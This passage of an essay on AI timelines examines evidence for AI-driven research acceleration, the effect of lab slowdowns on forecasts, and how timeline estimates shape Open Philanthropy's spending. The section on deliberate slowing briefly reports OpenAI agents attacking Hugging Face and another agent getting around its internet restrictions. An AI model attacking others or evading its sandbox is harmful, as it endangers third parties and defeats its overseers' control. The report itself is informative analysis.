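Naam also doubts that an acceleration has begun. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, although scores on other tests were rising. If better models were already making OpenAI's research much easier to automate, the improvement should be clearest on those real tasks. However, METR's investigation at Anthropic found enough acceleration for the AI Futures forecasters to make their dates much earlier in November. The investigation depended on Anthropic's cooperation, but it is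 the nearest thing to an outside check on the speed-up.

### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to turn this kind of evidence into a test. They measured AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress becomes self-sustaining if:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

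They took the return as 1 and the last factor as 6.5, the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research more than about 15% more productive.

To see whether this was happening, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, each point added (ln 4)/16, or about 9%. An average of 15% a point would have required a total gain of about elevenfold. Cunningham and colleagues also think fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between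 1.4 and 2 times, or 2% to 4% a point.

This is why they think the loop can't yet sustain an acceleration. They also think the loop is getting stronger, which an average over 16 points might not show. For example, if staff productivity doubled over the last four points, each of those points added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. The estimates of yearly software progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect for large models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the method and on how much of the development process each one covers. Keeping their other numbers gives:

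| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

A true fourfold gain would already be enough on the highest estimate, but a twofold gain would fall short in every row. Their conclusion is therefore reasonable for 2026, but just a few more model generations like the recent ones would put it in doubt.

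Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and further improvements to it can't make training more than twice as efficient. The spurt of progress then ends unless AI learns to improve the other process.

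The loop may also work mainly on tasks that a computer can check. AI could then keep getting better at finding new methods without learning to run a laboratory or judge which drug is worth developing, skills that Karnofsky's science description requires. The loop makes transformative AI by 2036 much more likely only if gains in AI research carry over to other work, and the evidence from 2026 is mostly about AI research.

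By 2025, forecasters were taking seriously the possibility that AI could speed up AI research. In a METR study in August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark knows more about the systems than most of the study's forecasters did, but his company benefits when investors believe in fast progress.

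### Deliberate slowing

All these calculations assume that companies go as fast as they can, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes chose to slow down. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. In September another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused other training of its most capable models and any work in which those models used tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer.

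In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier AI development worldwide that each side could verify. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation and a wider industry slowdown. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the responses. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as “a hoax” and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to rely on independent evaluators.

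Governments took cautious steps over the following weeks. The United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, takes effect in January 2027. None of these measures limits how much computing power a company may use or how quickly it may train new models.

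Local opposition may have slowed progress more directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count in which developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects because of it in the first three months of 2026.

The effect of a delay on the 2036 estimate depends on when the forecaster expects transformative AI. In the table, all progress stops at the end of 2026 for one, three or five years and then resumes where it left off. The first three rows use a constant yearly chance. The last two use a yearly chance of 6% for four years and 2% for six years, one with the higher chance first and the other with it last.

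| Forecast for the end of 2036 | No delay | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, constant chance | 10% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| Middle, constant chance | 30% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| High, constant chance | 50% | 46% | 38% | 29% |
| Higher chance in the first four years | 31% | 29% | 27% | 23% |
| Higher chance in the last four years | 31% | 26% | 17% | 10% |

A delay most reduces the estimated chance of transformative AI by 2036 for someone who expects the research feedback loop to become powerful in the early 2030s, because it pushes the most promising years past 2036. The reduction is much smaller for someone who expects growth in computing power to run out around 2030, because the years pushed past 2036 are the least promising ones.

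Real slowdowns would usually delay progress by less time than they last. If the whole industry worked at half speed for six years, the delay would be three years. If one company stopped and its rivals continued, the field would be delayed by at most that company's lead. Chip factories and data centres would probably keep growing during a pause in training, so companies could catch up quickly afterwards. Two weeks without any progress anywhere would lower a 30% forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

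A forecaster also has to allow for the chance that no long delay happens. Someone who starts at 30% and sees a one in five chance of a three-year halt should lower their estimate to about 28%. The adjustment is larger for forecasts that assume nobody deliberately slows development, such as the AI Futures Project's, because they give high probabilities for the next few years, which a halt would reduce more. A five-year halt would matter a great deal, but it would probably require a binding agreement between the United States and China, which by autumn 2026 had agreed only to talk.

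## 2016 to 2026: the estimate and the division of money between present and future causes

Karnofsky estimated the probability of transformative AI because he had money and staff to allocate. In 2016 he wrote that if he had thought it had a negligible chance of arriving within twenty years, risks from advanced AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but a lower priority. He considered twenty years urgent by the standards of philanthropy, which often takes a very long time to show results, especially when it helps a new field grow. The estimate also weakened his suspicion that early safety research would be wasted because AI methods might change completely before anyone needed it. Such a change is less likely if transformative AI arrives within two decades.

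### What a higher probability does to a budget

Suppose a grant does good only if transformative AI arrives by 2036. Its expected value is then proportional to the probability of that happening. If the grant is worth a fifth as much as the best alternative when the probability is 1%, it is worth twice as much at 10%, so the funder should make it. At 50% it is worth ten times as much, but the funder's decision is the same as at 10%.

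A whole budget can behave the same way. Suppose that doubling the money for a cause always adds the same amount of good. The best budget then divides money in proportion to how much each cause matters. If AI should get half the money at a probability of 10%, it should get about 9% at 1% and 83% at 50%, so going from 1% to 10% moves more money than going from 10% to 50%. This depends on how strong the case for AI is. If AI should get only 5% of the money at a probability of 10%, it should get 0.5% at 1% and 21% at 50%, so going from 10% to 50% moves more money.

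In 2016 Open Philanthropy was short of senior staff time, not money, and Karnofsky saw few grants that were ready to make. An estimate of 1% might have led him to assign his staff to other work, but he would have had no more researchers to fund even if the estimate had been 50%.

### Counting only people alive now

A rough calculation shows how the estimate affects the cost of saving a life. It excludes future generations and uses two illustrative assumptions: that transformative AI would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that $1 billion would reduce this risk by 0.1%, from 5% to 4.995%.

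Expected lives saved = people alive × chance of transformative AI by 2036 × chance that it kills everyone × relative reduction in risk

8.2 billion × 10% × 5% × 0.1% = 41,000

That is about $24,000 per life. At 35%, Cotra's 2022 figure, the same money saves about 143,500 expected lives, at roughly $7,000 each.

In GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the average cost per life saved by grants made from 2022 to 2024 ranges from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. GiveWell also estimates that a year of vitamin A supplements for one child costs about $2, so $3,500 pays for a year of supplements for roughly 1,750 children, which on average prevents one death.

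These averages somewhat overstate the good that additional donations to GiveWell would do, because the next dollar usually does less good than the average one. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants did 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, on average, but it generally considered any grant above 8 times. In 2026 it lowered that threshold to 6 times, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). If saving a life for $4,500 corresponds to the 16-fold average, doing the same amount of good at the new threshold costs $12,000. AI spending in the example matches the $12,000 figure at a probability of about 20% and the $4,500 figure at about 54%.

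The assumed reduction in risk matters far more than the date:

| Reduction in risk for $1 billion | Cost per life at 1% by 2036 | At 10% | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $24,000 | $2,400 | $700 | $490 |
| 0.1% | $244,000 | $24,000 | $7,000 | $4,900 |
| 0.01% | $2.4 million | $244,000 | $70,000 | $49,000 |

Forecasters who disagree strongly might put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% and 50%, which changes the cost by a factor of five. Two equally sensible people could disagree about the effect of $1 billion by a factor of 100, and no experiment could show which is right. The 5% is also very uncertain, and someone who thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone would divide every figure in the table by ten.

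The calculation still shows that the case for reducing AI risk depends less on concern for future people when timelines are short. If transformative AI arrives in 2110, almost nobody alive in 2026 will live to benefit from making it safe, so a donor has to care about people who don't yet exist to justify funding that work. If it arrives by 2036, most of the people at risk are already alive, and reducing the risk is partly a present cause. Karnofsky noted in 2018 that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth paying for on behalf of the current generation alone.

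Two adjustments make AI spending look worse. The first is to count years of life instead of lives. GiveWell's charities mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years, while the average person alive has perhaps 45 years left, so this raises the $24,000 to about $32,500. The second is to count what people alive now would lose from any delay to a beneficial technology. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that people who count only those already alive should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it did, a grant that delayed it by two and a half days would lose about as many expected lives as the 41,000 it saved. Preventing nearly all deaths is an extreme assumption,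 but the adjustment matters for grants that support a pause.

### Worldview diversification

In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy would not rely on converting every grant into a common unit and funding whatever scores highest to handle such comparisons. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. For example, some people think chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think they matter at least 1% to 10% as much.

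A funder who gives each view a 50% chance and uses the low estimate of 1% could count a chicken as 0.5% of a person. Helping 300,000 chickens would then be better than helping 1,000 people by the same amount, and helping 100,000 would be worse. But the result depends on the unit. If the unit is one human life, even a 10% chance that chickens matter gives them considerable weight, because there are billions of them. If the unit is one chicken's life, a person is worth an astronomical number of chickens under the human-centred view, so even a 10% chance that this view is right always favours helping people. There is no agreed way to choose between the units.

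Dividing money between long-termists, who judge grants by their effect on civilisation's distant future, and near-termists raises a similar problem. Many near-termists distrust speculative estimates of how good the future could be, so a funder who divides the money by multiplying such estimates has already rejected their view.

Karnofsky gave another argument in 2018. Suppose campaigns against cages improve 1,000 chicken-years of life per dollar, and a chicken counts for 0.5% of a person. The campaigns then improve the equivalent of five human years per dollar, compared with one year per $500 for GiveWell's charities. Suppose a funder could also pay $1 million for a rare disease treatment that would improve two million human years. Per dollar, the treatment would be about a thousand times as good as GiveWell's charities but less than half as good as the chicken campaigns. A funder who compared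 everything on a single scale would reject it, which Karnofsky thought was intuitively wrong.

He therefore proposed dividing the money into buckets, each with its own worldview and its own measure of success. The 2018 plan was as follows:

- **Long-term future.** Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital, much of it for reducing global catastrophic risks.
- **Straightforward charity.** About 10% would go to plainly helping people in need, for the time being through GiveWell's recommendations.
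- **Policy and scientific research.** Each would get at least $50 million a year for the next five years or so, partly to keep expert staff and advisers.
- **Farm animals.** The existing commitment would not shrink, but its growth was an open question.

The money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made the final decisions. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* explains that each bucket has its own standard for whether to make a grant or save the money.

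Under this system, the 2036 estimate affects how much money AI gets in total less than it would under a single scale. It mainly affects what the long-term bucket funds and how quickly. Karnofsky did allow for deals between buckets, in which one gets more money when money would be especially valuable to it. A high chance of transformative AI in the next few years is a good reason for such a deal, because the long-term bucket could get more now and the others could get more later.

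The percentages have no deep justification. Karnofsky called an equal split between worldviews blunt and unprincipled. He chose 10% for straightforward charity because less than 1% seemed clearly too small and more than 50% clearly too large. His colleagues on the board also worried that, without a substantial amount of ordinary charity, they might deceive themselves about their more ambitious projects.

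### Spending up to 2026

About 12% of the money that Open Philanthropy gave from 2017 to 2024 went to AI safety ($336 million of $2.8 billion), according to an unofficial count cited by Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-checked reference site. That is far below the 50% planned for the whole long-term bucket, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the bucket also covers other risks, such as pandemics, and money in it can be saved for later.

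Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, increased its commitments very quickly between 2024 and 2026. These figures are from its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
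| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by about September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100 million | about $100 million | $175 million, since increased |

The GiveWell figures for 2024 and 2025 are averages from a three-year commitment of $300 million. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its "near-term" commitment to $1 billion, but GiveWell doesn't state how many years this covers. I found no comparable yearly figures for farm animal welfare, though Coefficient Giving says it is significantly increasing that funding too.

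It estimates that its grants have already improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals, mostly through companies' promises to improve conditions in their supply chains.

Coefficient Giving's AI funding grew faster than the organisation had expected. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published in March, Alexander Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. A $10 million grant for a mathematicians' institute took 12 days from first conversation to approval.

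Shorter timelines are part of the reason. Berger had doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, but he wrote that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money. It has a team planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within the next few years, but it thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if timelines are long.

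Coefficient Giving directed about $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI. Funding for present causes has not fallen as a result, because the total has grown so much. Berger acknowledges that some budget decisions are still zero-sum, and the money for AI could have gone to GiveWell's charities instead.

Coefficient Giving also funds some of the research on timelines. It has renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years, and it funded AI Impacts in 2016 and 2018. The two groups' forecasts are therefore less independent of Coefficient Giving's own views than they look, though this doesn't show that their results are biased.

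### Spending now or investing

Advocates of patient philanthropy, such as the economist Philip Trammell, argue that donors can often do more good by investing and giving later. At a real return of 5%, $1 billion grows to about $131 billion in a century. But money for making transformative AI safe is useless once transformative AI has arrived. If *r* is the return and *h* the yearly chance of its arrival, a dollar invested for a year has an expected value of:

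(1 + *r*) × (1 − *h*)

With a 5% return and a constant yearly chance, this gives:

| Chance of transformative AI within ten years | Yearly chance | $1 after one year | $1 billion after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | $1.04 | $46 billion |
| 35% | 4.2% | $1.01 | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | 6.7% | $0.98 | $0.13 billion |

Waiting a year to spend is no longer worthwhile once the ten-year probability of transformative AI reaches about 39%. The calculation doesn't include the time organisations need to hire and train people, which is a reason to spend sooner, or the chance that funders may learn which work is useful, which is a reason to wait.

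Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model of a funder trying to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They contrasted this with earlier advice to spend just over 1% a year; funders were spending at most 3% at the time. At a 5% return, spending 35% a year would shrink a fund to less than a third of its size in three years.

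In most cases their best schedule was 5% to 15% better than spending just the interest. That is a small gain compared with the tenfold differences between rows in the earlier table, so choosing useful grants probably matters more than choosing the best year to make them.

The result also depends on what money is worth after AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that donors still benefit from any capital they have left after AGI, and that each doubling of it is equally valuable. This gives them a reason to save some money even if AGI is close.

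### Present causes with slow returns

Short timelines also affect the choice among present causes. A mosquito net protects a child almost immediately, but a new drug may take ten years to develop, and better schooling brings benefits over a working life. If transformative AI would make later benefits redundant, or kill the people who would receive them, only the benefits received before it arrives count. The table shows how much of a programme's original value remains under this assumption, with benefits spread evenly over the years given.

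| Programme | 10% by 2036 | 35% by 2036 | 50% by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net that protects for three years from now | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Drug that people use for 20 years, after ten years of development | 82% | 45% | 28% |
| Schooling that raises earnings from year 10 to year 50 | 73% | 31% | 17% |

The losses in the table are probably too large, because transformative AI could exist for decades before it changes life in poor countries. A child who learns to read in 2026 may need that skill in 2045 whatever AI companies have built by then. But drug research could lose value sooner than the table implies, if AI that is not yet transformative makes the same research much cheaper to do later.

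If transformative AI arrives soon, reforms for farm animals lose much less of their value than programmes to speed up economic growth. Coefficient Giving projects that the reforms it has helped to win will improve the lives of another 10 billion animals over the next ten years, if they stay in place. It still expanded its work on growth in 2025, which makes sense for a funder that divides its money among several views of the future.

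### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the claim that future generations make reducing existential risk enormously valuable. Suppose every century that people survive has value *v*, and every century has the same chance *r* of ending in extinction. The expected value of surviving this century is then:

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so the gain is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth only *v*, the value of one more century. The gain doesn't grow with the risk, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to protect.

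In the earlier example, $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 10% × 5% × 0.1%, or 1 in 200,000. Assuming 12 billion lives per century:

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future | Lives gained for $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | 300,000 | $3,300 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 6 million | $170 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 60 million | $17 |

If the risk stays at 20%, counting future people makes AI spending about as good as GiveWell's charities, but not thousands of times better. The value is astronomical only if the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. People who expect this often call the present a "time of perils". Safe transformative AI might end such a period by helping to prevent other catastrophes, but it might also keep producing new dangers. A high probability of transformative AI by 2036 is evidence that one danger is close,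 but not that later centuries will be safe.

Thorstad also argues that many estimates ignore the other risks people would still face after avoiding one catastrophe, and assume that the population will grow to fill whatever space is available, which low birth rates make doubtful. These objections are much weaker against a calculation that counts only people alive now.

### Small effects and forgone lives

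On the same assumptions, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a 1 in 200,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Giving it to GiveWell's charities would save about 220,000 people at $4,500 a life, and there is little doubt that it would save a great many.

The danger has a probability of 0.5% in the example, so this isn't Pascal's Mugging. The chance of making a difference is tiny because $1 billion solves only a thousandth of the problem. A voter or a single climate researcher is in a similar position. But a funder of mosquito nets can rely on averages over thousands of villages, while the outcome for AI happens only once.

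The estimate of 0.1% is also little more than a guess. Trials support many of GiveWell's programmes, but GiveWell (2017) still considers other evidence alongside its cost-effectiveness figures because the figures have many limitations. Suppose charities typically differ by a factor of ten in the good they do per dollar, and someone estimates that AI grants do ten times as much as the typical charity. If that estimate is typically off by a factor of 100, Karnofsky's 2011 adjustment for rough estimates, applied on a logarithmic scale, reduces the best guess to about 1.6 times. If it is typically off by a factor of two, the best guess stays above eight times. These best guesses are medians, so a funder who cares about averages will give more weight to the chance of an exceptionally good result.

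A grant can also do harm, for instance by prompting a regulation that moves AI development to less careful countries. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or one per $25,000. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm halves the expected benefit, so each unit costs $50,000. If the chance of harm were also 40%, the grant would have an expected benefit of zero, whatever the probability of transformative AI.

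### The 2025 dispute over past grants

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He claimed that Open Philanthropy had badly mistaken views about when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to cause ruin, and that these views had controlled its funding. His main examples were Cotra's 2020 median estimate of thirty years and a report in which her colleague Joe Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that such views would determine whether his institute got grants.

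He did not accept that admitting a 10% chance by 2036 was a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of it sinking within the week, just as others start heading for the lifeboats.

One commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin fairly summarised the funder's views in 2020. But he thought these views made little difference to technical grants, because people almost always prefer to act on the possibility of short timelines, where they expect to have more influence. He also recalled a staff member refusing to tell him their opinion, to avoid influencing grantees. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* says the organisation has no institutional view on AI.

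Another commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* believed most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. He quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was important to how highly he prioritized the cause. A funder who planned only for AI after 2050 would have chosen very different grants.

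Karnofsky replied that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed like plenty of reason to act urgently. Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years. He thought following the people with the shortest timelines would often have made its decisions worse, because many of them wanted less work on policy and more money for anything that could plausibly use it.

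Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that when funders say they doubt the danger but will pay for some papers just in case, researchers learn what the funders want to hear, and the papers do more harm than good. He based this mostly on his impression from outside. A commenter offered more specific evidence, saying that Open Philanthropy had considered giving Yudkowsky's institute between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. That is evidence of caution about the institute, but it doesn't show that long timelines were the cause.

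The defenders have the better case about which grants Open Philanthropy chose. Its 2016 reasoning explicitly relied on the possibility of transformative AI within twenty years, and a funder can act on a 10% chance of that without expecting it to happen. Yudkowsky has a stronger case about the amount. AI spending rose from $168 million in 2024 to an expected $1 billion or more in 2026. Coefficient Giving names shorter timelines as one reason, so believing in short timelines earlier would probably have led to more spending before 2024. It is much less clear that the extra money would have helped, since the field had few people to fund. Even after Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, he didn't wish he had pushed money out faster.
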